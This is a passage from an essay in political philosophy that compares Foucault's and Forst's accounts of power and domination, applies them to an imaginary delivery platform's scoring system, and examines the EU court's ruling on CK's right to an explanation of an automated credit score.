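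This defence is convincing about ideals but weaker about their foundations. Suppose a manager believes that unquestioned obedience makes people happier and better. Foucault's standard gives her no reason to change her mind, and Habermas would say that this was his complaint. But few theories could persuade her, and Habermas's own foundation is open to dispute. For most practical purposes, it matters more whether people who accept the standard can use it to reach clear verdicts, since a prison officer who agrees with Foucault still has to decide how to act.

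### Other defences

Some of Foucault's defenders do not rely on a standard of minimal domination. In *Revising Foucault*, Koopman (2010) argues that Habermas and others wrongly took Foucault to mean that modern power leaves no place for freedom. On Koopman's reading, power and freedom are "reciprocal but incompatible", so people can neither separate them completely nor merge them. The sensible response is therefore to experiment with new ways of living rather than seek freedom from all power. In a later book, *Genealogy as Critique*, Koopman holds that genealogy traces how practices emerged and what dangers they carry, without judging the practices wrong. Readers learn that the practices could be otherwise and decide for themselves how to respond.

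Mascaretti (2019), in *Foucault, Normativity, and Freedom*, replies that "danger" is already a value word. Foucault said his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous", and concluded that there is always something to do. But a danger is the possibility of something bad happening to someone. A critic who warns that AI hiring software is dangerous has to say what might happen and why it would be bad, so Koopman's defence only postpones the need for a standard.

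In *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons*, Tiisala locates freedom in the practice of reasoning. People learn concepts by being trained to use them, and mostly cannot state the rules they follow. These rules limit what they can think and intend. Foucault's histories make the rules explicit, so people can assess and revise them. This gives people more freedom, although they can never step outside all such rules. Suppose a delivery company divides its couriers' time into "active" and "idle", and counts waiting outside a restaurant as idle. Couriers who have picked up these words may find it hard even to say that waiting is work, but they can dispute the rule once somebody states it.

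Tiisala openly relies on an ideal of autonomy, understood as governing oneself by rules one can examine. That makes his defence easier to justify to a Kantian than Freyenhagen's, but it also brings back the kind of humanist value that Foucault distrusted.

In his sceptical reading, Garcia takes the opposite course and agrees with Freyenhagen that criticism doesn't need a foundation. But Garcia finds the value of Foucault's work in its historical analyses, so his reading is less useful to someone who has to rank two arrangements. Freyenhagen at least says what to compare, which makes that defence the most useful of these for ranking them.

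### Why should fixity be bad?

Constitutional rights are a difficult case for a standard that treats fixed relations as worse than changeable ones, because these rights are deliberately made hard to repeal. Foucault is very unlikely to have opposed this, since he named rules of law among the means of reducing domination and linked his standard to the political struggle for rights.

A defender can answer that a fixed rule may keep a relation between people open. If a law forbids employers to dismiss anyone for joining a union, and no government can easily repeal it, workers can put pressure on an employer without fearing for their jobs. In another interview, which Mascaretti quotes, Foucault said the important question was whether a society's constraints leave people free to change them, and he called constraints intolerable when the people affected have no means of doing so. Most constitutions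 can be amended, though it takes time and broad agreement.

The answer only partly succeeds. The constitution also affects a majority that wants to take away a minority's right to vote, and it is very hard for that majority to amend. Most people think the minority's protection matters more than the majority's frustration. Defending that view requires the claim that everyone is entitled to an equal political voice, which goes beyond a dislike of fixed relations.

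Parenting raises a different difficulty. A baby can do little to resist its parents and cannot change places with them, so the relation is close to domination on both dimensions. Yet Freyenhagen says that, for Foucault, there need not be anything wrong with parenting. In the interview, Foucault likewise saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than the pupils telling them what to do. He objected to a teacher's "arbitrary and unnecessary authority". The two dimensions do not test whether authority is arbitrary or unnecessary. Pupils may find it equally hard to defy a teacher who forbids them to run into the road and one who humiliates them for fun. To say that only the second teacher's authority is arbitrary and unnecessary, we have to ask what each teacher's authority is for and whether there are good reasons for it.

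Reversibility doesn't guarantee that a relation is good either. Two brothers who take turns tormenting each other have a highly reversible relationship. Foucault could reply, surely rightly, that domination is not the only evil. But then an employer could score well on both dimensions and still pay badly or send people out on dangerous roads.

### A platform that manages its workers

An imaginary delivery company shows how to apply the two dimensions to an AI system. Its software offers couriers jobs at a stated fee and gives each courier a score out of 100. Couriers lose two points for refusing a job and gain one for completing a job. The software automatically suspends anyone whose score falls below 70.

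The software is a technique of government in Foucault's sense. The relation to assess is the one between the couriers and the company, because the company chose the scoring rules and can change them. Whether couriers can outwit the software matters less.

To assess couriers' room to resist, an investigator would first ask what happens when they refuse a job. Samir has 76 points. He can refuse three jobs in a row, which takes him to 70, but a fourth refusal takes him to 68 and the software suspends him. After three refusals, he has to earn points back before he can safely refuse another job, even though the company may truthfully say that couriers are free to turn down any job. The investigator would also ask whether Samir could work for a rival, whether a person with authority to restore his account would hear his appeal, and whether he can contact other couriers.

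Reversibility depends on whether couriers can ever direct what the company does. They might bargain over the scoring rules, elect people to a body that sets them, or give managers ratings that affect the managers' pay. A feedback button would not count unless somebody had to act on the feedback. If all the couriers log off at six one evening and the company has to raise its fees, they have resisted. But if the company changes the software a week later so that the tactic no longer works, and couriers still have no say over fees, they are in much the same position as the wives who took money from their husbands.

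The next table compares three versions of the company. The scores out of ten are invented, and a higher score means less domination.

| Version | Room to resist | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusals cost points, there is no rival and no appeal, and couriers have no say over the rules | 3 | 2 |
| B: refusals are free, there are two rivals and a fair appeal, but couriers have no say over the rules | 8 | 2 |
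| C: like A, except that an elected couriers' council can change some of the rules | 3 | 7 |

Version B is better than A, because it gives couriers more room to resist and is equally reversible. C is also better than A, because it is more reversible and leaves them the same room to resist. But B and C each do better on one dimension. To rank them, someone has to give room to resist a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and reversibility the remaining weight:

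B = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

C = 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w

B ranks above C if *w* is more than 0.5, and below C if it is less. Freyenhagen gives no weights, and the couriers may disagree about them. A student who delivers meals on Fridays might prefer B because she can easily leave. Samir might prefer C if he supports a family and expects to do this work for years. The standard therefore gives only a partial ranking, but that is often enough. A critic can say that version A should give couriers either a fair appeal or a say over the rules without deciding which matters more.

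The investigator should also look for effects of domination. Suppose four in ten appeals succeed in version B, but only one suspended courier in fifty files one. Couriers may wrongly believe that appealing is pointless. Or appeals may take a month, when most couriers need money by the weekend. The company or a regulator could tell a randomly chosen half of newly suspended couriers how often appeals succeed. If many more couriers in that half appealed than in the other, a false belief had been holding them back. If not, the investigator should look for an obstacle such as the delay. In the interview, Foucault listed teaching people what they do not know about their working conditions as one way to criticise domination.

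### Can people shaped by power judge their own freedom?

Samir may say that he feels free. He chooses his hours, takes pride in his score and calls himself his own boss. Schubert argues that such statements are weak evidence and that "we do not know how free we really are", because modern forms of government often work by encouraging freedom. On this account, which draws on studies of neoliberalism, a productive worker has to be creative and self-reliant, and managers may even welcome resistance to inefficient procedures because it helps improve them. Samir has several courses of action open to him, but the company may have taught him to think of freedom as choosing his own hours, so that he never asks who sets the fees.

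The two dimensions avoid part of this problem, because an investigator can count refusals, suspensions and successful appeals without asking how anybody feels. But people still have to decide which options are worth counting, and power has shaped the investigator's judgement as well as Samir's.

Schubert's solution, which also bore on Nadia's case, is for institutions to secure people's ability to criticise what has shaped them. This criticism has no end point, because people can always question their latest conclusion too. Schubert borrows an argument from the political philosopher Philip Pettit to explain why the ability needs institutions. The subjects of a kindly dictator may suffer no interference, but only as long as he stays kind. Pettit and his allies therefore want laws that would protect people even if the ruler changed. Similarly, Samir may have learned to question his score because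 a friend happened to work in software. Other couriers can count on learning this only if an institution, such as a school or a union, teaches it.

Those institutions have to survive governments and companies that would like to close them, which brings back the difficulty about constitutional rights. Schubert admits that in Foucault's vocabulary a lasting arrangement is a form of government, and a completely secure one would be domination. He therefore rejects the idea, which he finds in many of Foucault's defenders, that less government always means more freedom. He would instead judge institutions by whether they produce people who can criticise them. A union course that taught couriers to disbelieve everything the company told them would only replace one influence with another, so a better course would also teach them to question the union.

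## Using Forst's standard: the right to justification

A good union course would teach Samir to ask why he loses two points for refusing a job. Rainer Forst holds that the company owes him an answer, and that only some answers are acceptable. Forst calls this the right to justification, and it is the normative half of his theory. The other half describes how power works, whether good or bad. Forst uses the word "justification" in both halves but with different meanings, and many disputes about his work come from confusing the two.

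### How power works through reasons

In *Noumenal Power*, Forst (2013) defines power as A's capacity to motivate B to think or do something that B would not otherwise have thought or done. Forst notes that this is close to Dahl's definition, but he includes what B thinks as well as what B does, and he specifies that power works through B's acceptance of a reason. He calls such power "noumenal" after *nous*, the Greek word for mind.

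The reason can be a bad one, and it can come from an argument, advice, seduction, an order or a threat. A robber who points a gun at a cashier gives her a reason to open the till. In Forst's descriptive sense, she sees a "justification" for opening it, although she doesn't think the robber has any right to the money. People can also accept reasons almost blindly, as when a woman follows local ideas about how a decent woman behaves.

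If people stop accepting the reason, the power disappears. Forst's example is a kidnapper, who has power over a family while they believe his threats. If they stop taking him seriously, he can still kill the hostage, but killing the hostage would show that he has lost the power he wanted. When the police handcuff a man and carry him away, he isn't *doing* anything, so at that moment they are using force on him rather than power. Forst adds that pure cases of force are rare, because most violence also frightens the victim or the people watching.

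Power in this sense must also be intentional. If A changes B's behaviour only as a side effect, Forst calls this influence. He then distinguishes power from three related ideas, which the table illustrates with an imaginary landowner.

| Term | What Forst means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Someone changes what others think or do through reasons they accept | The landowner persuades a farmer to plant barley |
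| Rule | Power within a lasting order that rests on broad religious, historical or moral justifications | Villagers let the landowner settle disputes because his family always has |
| Domination | An unequal relation that nobody could justify and that people can hardly question, because it seems natural or because threats protect it | Only sons can inherit a lease, the priest calls this God's will, and families who complain lose their land |
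| Violence | Physical force replaces any exchange of reasons | The landowner's men drag a family out of its house |

Rule can be good or bad. Forst regrets that translators usually render Max Weber's word *Herrschaft* (rule) as "domination", because this makes all government sound oppressive. Of the four definitions, only the one for domination contains a value judgement. To apply it, a critic has to know what people could justify, which requires the other half of Forst's theory.

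### The two tests

The right to justification entitles people to reasons for the rules and power they live under, and to an equal part in making those rules. The reasons have to pass two tests. Reciprocity means nobody may claim what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. Generality means nobody may leave out the objections of anyone the rule affects.

Samir's company fails the test of reciprocity if it requires couriers to explain every refusal within a minute but suspends them without explanation. It also fails if it defends the scores by saying that they reward dedication to the brand, since couriers who work for the money need not care about the brand. Now suppose the company and the elected couriers' council agree to penalise refusals on Friday evenings only. The agreement may be reciprocal between the company and the council, but it is not general,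 because most of the Friday couriers are students, who have no vote for the council and whom nobody consulted.

According to a review of Forst's book *The Right to Justification*, the reasons must be ones that people cannot reject reciprocally and generally. A rule fails if someone *could* reject it on grounds that pass these tests, so a manager who opposes appeals because he enjoys having the last word cannot veto them. The tests do not settle every question. Several fee scales might pass, and the couriers and the company would still have to choose one.

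The right to justification also covers how choices are made. In *The rational critique of social unreason* (2023), Forst remarks that a kind dictator or a correctly programmed distribution machine could give people all the goods they need, but he thinks justice also requires that people determine their social and political order themselves. He therefore recognises two dimensions of domination: living under rules that nobody can justify, and living under conditions that prevent people from demanding a justification. A company that paid its couriers generously but punished them for asking about the scores would still dominate them in the second way.

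### What this adds to Foucault

Forst agrees with much of Foucault's account, including that power is productive and that it works on people who could act otherwise. But he thinks Foucault made each system of power look more uniform than it was, and kept treating power as an imposition even while denying that it was purely negative. Power can also enlarge people's freedom. A teacher who gives her pupils the arguments they need to contradict her exercises power in Forst's sense, because she changes what they think.

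Fraser asked why anyone should prefer struggle to submission. Forst can answer that people have reason to resist power when those who exercise it cannot justify it to them. He states this standard openly, which answers Habermas's complaint about hidden values. He also avoids the problem of identifying people's real interests. A critic of the village's inheritance rule need only show that the sons claim a right they refuse their sisters, and that the priest's argument assumes a belief others may not share. The critic does not have to show that the daughters secretly long to farm. Similarly, the video service would owe Nadia reasons for how it ranks clips even though she is content, but this wouldn't show that the service has made her life worse.

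The right to justification also handles cases that were awkward for a standard of minimal domination. A majority that wants to abolish a minority's right to vote is claiming a vote that it would refuse to others, so the minority may block the change even if that makes the constitution very hard to change. A teacher can justify forbidding pupils to run into the road, but not humiliating them for fun. The right also makes Walzer's comparison of regimes easier, because a critic can ask how far people in each country can demand reasons and reject bad ones.

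Parental power over small children remains a difficult case for Forst's standard. In *Noumenal power revisited* (2018), a reply to seven critics, Forst says he would have to think hard about whether legitimate parental power always rests on reasons that both sides share. A two-year-old, for example, can't assess the case for vaccination. Asking what the child could accept later still requires an adult to judge on the child's behalf, much as critics did when they appealed to Nadia's informed self.

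### Do structures work around reasons?

Hayward argues in *On structural power* (2018) that social structures affect what people do both through their thinking and independently of it. Once a norm becomes part of an institution, it sets incentives for everyone, and people also learn practical, bodily habits from it. She returns to the US Federal Housing Administration's rules on segregated housing, which constrained even a white buyer who rejected the racist beliefs behind them.

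Forst replies that this buyer acts on beliefs too. The buyer may think that nobody can change the system, that it follows from the laws of economics, or that going along with it is best for his children. Forst regards the belief that there is no alternative as one of the strongest supports any structure can have. He says even the bodily habits Hayward describes involve knowledge, although people may be unable to put it into words.

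Forst is right that incentives move only people who understand them and want something, but this doesn't explain all of the constraint. Even if the buyer stops believing the system is inevitable, the agency still won't insure a house on a mixed street. A black family that the rules exclude loses the house whatever it believes. The beliefs that explain the family's situation are those of officials, lenders and other buyers, so a researcher who asked only what the family accepted would miss the cause.

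Forst's fuller account of structures can describe this case. He says that a structure gives some people "noumenal capital", a standing that gets others to comply without an argument each time. Priests, officers and employers all have it. The housing agency had it with lenders, and used it to limit what other people could do. But Forst's short definition, in which A changes B's reasons, has to be extended to include C, who is worse off as a result.

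### Does power have to be intentional?

Lukes (2018), in *Noumenal power*, accepts that power is a relation between agents but rejects Forst's claim that they exercise it intentionally. He points out that people often comply when no one has tried to make them. Forst replies using Lukes's example of a bureaucrat whom others obey without his doing anything. If the bureaucrat knows this and counts on it, he is exercising power. If he is unaware of it, he has power, and it has effects, but he isn't exercising it.

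This dispute matters for software, though it is partly about words. Suppose a news recommender narrows what people read, and its makers have never noticed. Forst would call this influence rather than power. But he also counts knowingly accepting an effect as exercising power, so makers who see the figures and leave the recommender unchanged exercise power from then on. A critic using his terms therefore needs to find out what the company knew.

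Several critics thought Forst treated people as too rational. He replied that emotions have content, since people who hate know whom they hate and usually have a story about why, even if the deeper cause is hidden from them. Lies, drill and stereotypes can put reasons into people's heads without persuading them of anything. This reply lets the theory cover many more cases but makes it harder to say what the theory rules out.

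### The secret curfew

Besch (2021) presses that point in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?* by asking what makes power noumenal. Ruling out two other answers leaves the possibility that the powerful do something, by whatever means, that gives others a reason on which they then act intentionally. An effect on someone's mind cannot be enough, because tasty strawberries also give people a reason to eat more. If power had to work by argument, the theory would be false, since people also use bribes and guns.

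Besch has a counterexample to this last version. Someone wants to keep villagers off the streets after midnight without letting them know that anyone wants this. Persuading them to stay in would give away his aim, so he secretly drugs the water supply. At midnight they are all asleep and off the streets, as he wanted, but they are not acting for a reason, or acting at all.

Forst could reply that drugging people is force rather than power, like handcuffing them. He holds that a theory of social power need not cover what people do to one another as physical objects. Besch expects this answer and finds it implausible. If the man had been unable to drug the water and had needed to persuade everyone, he would have had less power, but Forst's definition implies he would have had more.

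Besch seems right about ordinary usage, and the example has practical equivalents. A landlord's software might lock a tenant's front door from midnight to six while she sleeps, controlling where she can go without giving her any reason. Anyone who looked only for accepted reasons would overlook the lock. The right to justification still applies, because the tenant can demand reasons for the lock whether we call it power or force.

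### Does the market dominate everyone?

Albena Azmanova, a political theorist, thinks Forst overlooks a whole kind of domination. Azmanova (2018), in *Relational, structural and systemic forms of power*, separates three kinds:

- Relational domination comes from an unequal distribution of resources such as money or knowledge. Higher minimum wages can reduce it.
- Structural domination comes from institutions such as the private ownership of factories, which lets owners profit from other people's labour. Higher wages leave it in place.
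- Systemic domination is everyone's subjection to the logic of the system, which under capitalism is competition for profit. It binds owners as well as workers.

She argues that Forst cannot recognise systemic domination because he defines domination as the arbitrary rule of some people over others. She adds that people who fight for a fair place in a system can end up strengthening it. By her account, women who campaigned for equality in the labour market also gave competition for profit more legitimacy.

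Forst asks who is supposed to dominate the capitalists. The system may constrain them, but he doubts that it forces them to act as they do, and mentions Friedrich Engels, who worked in his family's textile business while supporting Karl Marx. In Forst's view, saying that the system itself dominates people treats it as a kind of person, excuses those who profit from it, and implies that racism dominates racists.

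Suppose ten delivery firms each pay couriers £5 a job, and any firm that paid £6 would lose its customers to the other nine. The owners have little choice about fees, but it would be odd to say that anyone dominates them. The couriers can still ask legislators to justify a market with no minimum fee. Azmanova herself complains that such constraints need a justification, so Forst's standard can apply to her case even if the constraints don't count as "domination" in his sense.

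Forst's standard is harder to apply to what she calls alienation. Everyone in a society, rich and poor, might spend their lives competing for things that are not worth having. If they all had an equal say and nobody objected, a critic would have no excluded objection to take up. Forst accepts that such a life could be impoverished without being unjust, but says that a critic of it would need an account of a good life.

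### Objections to the right itself

Sameer Bajaj and Enzo Rossi ask whether the right follows from the description. Bajaj and Rossi (2018), in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, attribute this argument to Forst:

1. To be subject to power is to be moved by reasons.
2. Reasons cannot move people who do not recognise them.
3. Power therefore requires recognition.
4. Recognition requires justification.
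5. Power therefore requires justification.

They reject the fourth step because a man who obeys out of fear of the secret police recognises a reason to obey, even though nobody has justified anything to him.

The argument uses "justification" in two senses. If the word covers any reason that seems good enough to the person acting, the man's fear is a justification, but it gives him no claim against the police. If it means a reason that passes the two tests, he has none, and the fourth step is false. The existence of power does not establish a right on either reading. Forst agrees, at least in his 2018 reply, where he writes that "a descriptive theory cannot ground a normative one". The objection therefore defeats this argument but not the right itself, provided Forst has another argument for it.

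On Bajaj and Rossi's account, Forst grounds the right to justification in what people take for granted when they argue about morality. Someone who tells others what they must do claims to have reasons that also apply to them, and so is already committed to giving such reasons.

Bajaj and Rossi test Forst's standard with two citizens. Maxine supports a tax because it best respects everyone's right to justification. Shivani opposes it because she is a utilitarian and judges policies by their effect on total welfare. If Maxine insists, Shivani can accuse her of imposing her own values, which Forst's reciprocity test forbids. Maxine might answer that Shivani relies on the right herself whenever she argues. But Forst himself argued, against Habermas, that the rules of argument do not by themselves create a moral duty to follow them. He holds that people must also have an insight that they owe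 others justification. Bajaj and Rossi reply that Shivani can argue perfectly rationally without that insight.

This is a more serious objection, although the tax is not the best case for it. If Shivani opposes the tax, has her arguments heard and loses the vote, nobody has violated her right. The conflict becomes real if she would deny some minority a hearing whenever that raised total welfare. Maxine would then have to overrule her by relying on the conviction that people have equal standing to demand reasons, which is not a neutral position. Many people share this conviction, and Forst states it openly, but an opponent can reject it without contradicting herself.

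The tests may also be hard to apply. In *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, Besch argues that the reciprocity test relies on an idea of the reasonable that leads to a regress, because people must know which objections are reasonable before they can apply the test, but need the test to find out. This does little harm in easy cases, since no one needs a full theory to see that the company demands explanations it won't give. But when sincere people with different values disagree, the tests may give no clear answer.

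Azmanova doubts that people can step far enough outside their society to use the tests critically. They learn what counts as a good reason from their families, schools and jobs, so they may accept whatever the system teaches them to accept. Forst concedes that no language of reason can in fact break through every closed set of beliefs, but holds that people always have the capacity in principle. A capacity in principle is little help to villagers who have never heard anyone question the inheritance rule. They would first need a school, a newspaper or a visitor to show them that other villages do things differently. Forst welcomes Foucault's genealogies for this purpose.

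### Must there be somebody behind the pattern?

Forst's theory can describe a pattern that nobody directs. In *Noumenal Power* he gives the example of women who still follow patriarchal rules after the patriarch has gone or stopped trying to dominate them. The old justifications still shape what they do. Forst calls this influence because he holds that structures do not exercise power and only give people opportunities to exercise it.

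Forst is stricter about domination, insisting that there is "no group domination without dominating groups", and he counts a social class as a group that can dominate. When the causes of an injustice are hard to trace, he says, critics should ask who benefits from it and who could change it but doesn't. This keeps attention on who is responsible, but it stretches the idea of an agent, because a class doesn't make decisions as a body. Many of the white home buyers in Hayward's example profited from segregation without planning it or even approving of it.

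Suppose the landowner and the priest have both left the village, and families still pass every lease to a son. The sons would gladly share the land but think their sisters don't want it, while the sisters do want it but think their brothers would be angry. No group is dominating another, so by Forst's strict statement there is no domination, although the sisters lose the same land as before. The rule still fails the test of reciprocity. Any sister can ask her brother, her parents or the clerk who registers the leases to justify it, and any of them could help change it. Forst's right can therefore apply where power has no holder, as long as somebody can answer and act on the answer.

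## Applying the right to justification to an automated credit decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a bad credit risk. She spent years trying to make the credit agency account for the score. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), in which she appears only as CK.

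The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

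In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty, so CK took the city to court.

The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed the data the agency had used, such as date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula, CK's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court also noticed that the information CK had received suggested her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

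### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the calculation, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must also explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it had sent her.

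The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose the agency averages three values out of 100, and CK gets 70 for her age, 20 for her district and 45 for the time she has lived at her address. Her score is (70 + 20 + 45) / 3 = 45, and the operator requires 50. She learns almost nothing from being told that the values are weighted equally. If she learns that a district value of 35 would have raised her score to 50, she can check that the agency has her correct address and object that her neighbours' unpaid bills are not hers. The Court thought explanations matter because the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for it.

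If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. But CK did not gain an automatic right to the formula, or to the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute.

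### Who had power over whom

The agency had power over the operator in Forst's sense, because the operator accepted the score as a reason to refuse CK. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot deflect every complaint by saying that it only supplies scores and its customers decide.

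CK herself fits Forst's definition less well. Neither company changed her mind, since she wanted the contract before and after the refusal. Like the black families whom US housing rules excluded in Hayward's example, she lost out because of what other people accepted.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses a wider definition of power that covers her directly. One person can have power over another by affecting how well their life goes, changing their options, or influencing their beliefs and desires. The refusal removed one of her options. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how large and robust its effects on a person are), its scope (how much of their life it covers), and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). The power to refuse her a €10 contract is small in degree and scope, unless landlords and banks use the same score. Its concentration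 may still be high, because one agency's scoring rule applies to everyone it assesses.

Lazar also thinks an AI system may itself have power if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. CK's case does not require this claim, because the agency chose the scoring rule and could change it.

### Whether the reasons pass Forst's tests

The operator refused CK on the ground that she was not creditworthy. A firm that bills its customers after serving them has an interest in whether they will pay, and CK would probably want to know the same if somebody owed her money. The reason therefore passes the test of reciprocity in principle, but it justifies only refusals based on scores that predict payment. It cannot justify refusing someone whose own report suggests very good credit standing until the agency explains the discrepancy.

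The appeal to trade secrecy is harder to justify. The agency used facts about CK's life without needing her approval, then claimed secrecy for what it had done with them. The risk that competitors would copy the formula or applicants would try to game it may have justified withholding some details, but it did not justify refusing to tell CK what had counted against her. The Austrian rule would normally have let secrecy prevail without anyone weighing her interest in knowing. The Court's procedure comes closer to reciprocity because it puts both sides' claims before a third party.

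Generality extends the right to object to everyone else whom the scoring affects. People who always pay their bills can object if the agency marks them down for living in a poor district. Recent immigrants can object if it treats a short time at an address as a warning sign. Existing customers can object if the operator accepts everyone, because they might have to cover the losses. If the operator replaced scoring with a €200 deposit from each new customer, it would still exclude some of the people whom scoring now excludes. A practice is defensible only if the operator can answer all of these objections, and more than one practice might qualify. The operator could, for example, use a score that ignores districts or ask for a small deposit only from people with low scores.

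CK could contest the decision, since the GDPR generally entitles people in her position to have a human intervene, to state their view and to challenge the result. But more than five years after she won a final ruling in October 2019, courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. Few people would persist that long over €10 a month. Her legal rights also covered only the decision about her, and gave her no part in choosing the factors or the threshold. Forst's right to justification includes a say over the rules, so it demands more than the GDPR does.

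### Explaining a score and justifying the practice

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which also shows why the decision was right. The Court required an explanation, so an agency could comply fully by telling CK that she was refused the contract because of her district, without defending the use of districts.

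A defence would need evidence about who pays. Suppose the operator earns €96 over two years from a customer who pays, and loses €120 on one who does not. If *p* is the chance that an applicant won't pay, the expected gain from accepting that applicant is

96(1 − p) − 120p = 96 − 216p

This is positive as long as *p* is below about 0.44. Refusing people who score 45 therefore makes commercial sense only if more than about 44% of them would fail to pay. The operator cannot tell this from its records, because it turns these people away, but it could accept a few hundred of them at random and count how many fail to pay. If only 10% failed to pay, the operator would gain €74.40 on average from each person accepted and would have no business reason for its threshold. If 60% failed to pay, it would have a reason, though the other 40% could still ask whether it had a fairer way of identifying them.

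In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar proposes three standards for power that people exercise through algorithms. It should serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and belong to those with the authority to use it. Applied to CK's case, these standards show what a justification would have to add to an explanation.

| Question | What an explanation can tell CK | What a justification would add |
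|---|---|---|
| What is the power for? | The score estimates whether she will pay | Evidence that it does so accurately, and that the losses it prevents are worth the refusals it causes |
| How do the companies exercise it? | Which of her data counted, and how | A defence of those factors, equal treatment of similar applicants and a prompt appeal |
| Who exercises it? | The agency sets the scoring rule and the operator relies on it | Grounds for letting a private agency set a standard for so many people |

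Lazar argues that good ends are not enough to justify power, because even power used well is in tension with individual freedom, equal relations between citizens and their collective control over their society. He illustrates the question of authority with COMPAS, a secret algorithm that informs decisions about pretrial detention in the United States. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, nobody could have had that much influence without going through legislatures or courts.

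*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that people who govern have a duty to explain their decisions. To govern, in this sense, is to settle on, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution works. People who govern must make it possible for reasonably competent members of the community to find out whether they do so legitimately and with proper authority, and nobody can find this out about a secret or unintelligible process. They owe the explanation to the whole political community, in addition to anything they may owe the person concerned.

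Lazar's examples of governing are government agencies that use such systems in administration or justice, and social media companies that police speech or select what people see. Whether a credit agency governs is debatable. A single phone company choosing its customers hardly governs, but if most lenders adopt an agency's scores and thresholds, the agency comes close to setting the rules on who may borrow.

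The community would also need different information than CK does. Lazar holds that whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience wants to do and can understand. CK wants to challenge a refusal, so she needs to know what counted against her. A regulator or journalist who wants to judge the scoring system needs to know how often it is wrong, and for whom.

### When a system gives no reason at all

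CK at least knew that the operator had refused her. Suppose instead that its website hides the cheapest contract from anyone who scores below 50, and she never learns that the contract exists. The website has reduced her options, though nobody has persuaded her, threatened her or deceived her with a statement.

The agency is better described as having noumenal power over the managers, with consequences for CK, than as using force on her. The website limits her options only because managers accepted low scores as a reason to hide the offer. This resembles force in one respect, because it works whatever she believes, but the website does not physically confine her as the software lock on the front door confined the tenant.

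Neither description settles whether anything is wrong. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar describes how Meta put a four-foot boundary around users' avatars in its virtual world, Horizons, to stop others from invading their personal space. The software makes the harassment impossible rather than giving would-be harassers a reason to stop. Yet nearly every user could accept the rule, including those who would like to break it but would not want others to do the same to them.

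The hidden contract is different because CK cannot question a decision she doesn't know about. Forst counts conditions that prevent people from demanding a justification as domination, and her ignorance is one such condition. The operator would dominate her by withholding reasons, even if its scoring were accurate. This charge is weaker in the real case because she could demand reasons and several courts took her side. It applies better to the Austrian rule on trade secrets, under which a company could normally have defeated such a demand by showing that an answer would reveal a trade secret. The domination is minor when the contract is worth €10, but the same rule would have covered a refused mortgage.

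Giving reasons can also increase a company's power in Forst's sense. If CK learns that changing address lowers her score, she has a reason to stay in a flat she dislikes. A secret score could be used to refuse her credit, but it could not have influenced her in this way. An agency that publishes its factors should therefore be ready to defend the behaviour those factors encourage.

### The case against relying on explanations

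Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations from AI systems do much for the people who receive them. They find that the legal practice of giving reasons has four purposes: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect those involved as people who act for reasons, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on pressure on a human being, which is absent when a scoring program makes the decision. An official who has to write down reasons tends to think more slowly, and worries about what colleagues or a reviewing court will say.

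Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations fail at or are unsuited to the first three purposes but are very good at strengthening authority. An explanation can make people more willing to accept a decision, whether or not the decision is right, and companies and language models can both produce misleading explanations. The researchers therefore think a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good.

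CK's experience partly supports this argument. The information she first received did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, and a more plausible account might have satisfied her. But because she persisted, a court noticed the mismatch. People also choose the factors and the threshold, and a manager who expects to defend a district penalty before a judge may drop it. The argument is therefore strong against explanations that nobody checks, but weaker when a court can compare the explanation with the calculation.

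Even an accurate explanation may do little good by itself. Robodebt's averaging was easy to explain but still unlawful. A trial in which the operator accepts some low-scoring applicants would reveal more about a scoring system than any number of letters explaining individual scores.

### Where EU law stands in late 2026

The judgment interprets the current GDPR, but the European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, the regulation's rule on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in February that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. In March, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft compromise among member states that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). That draft was a step in negotiations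 and did not change the law.

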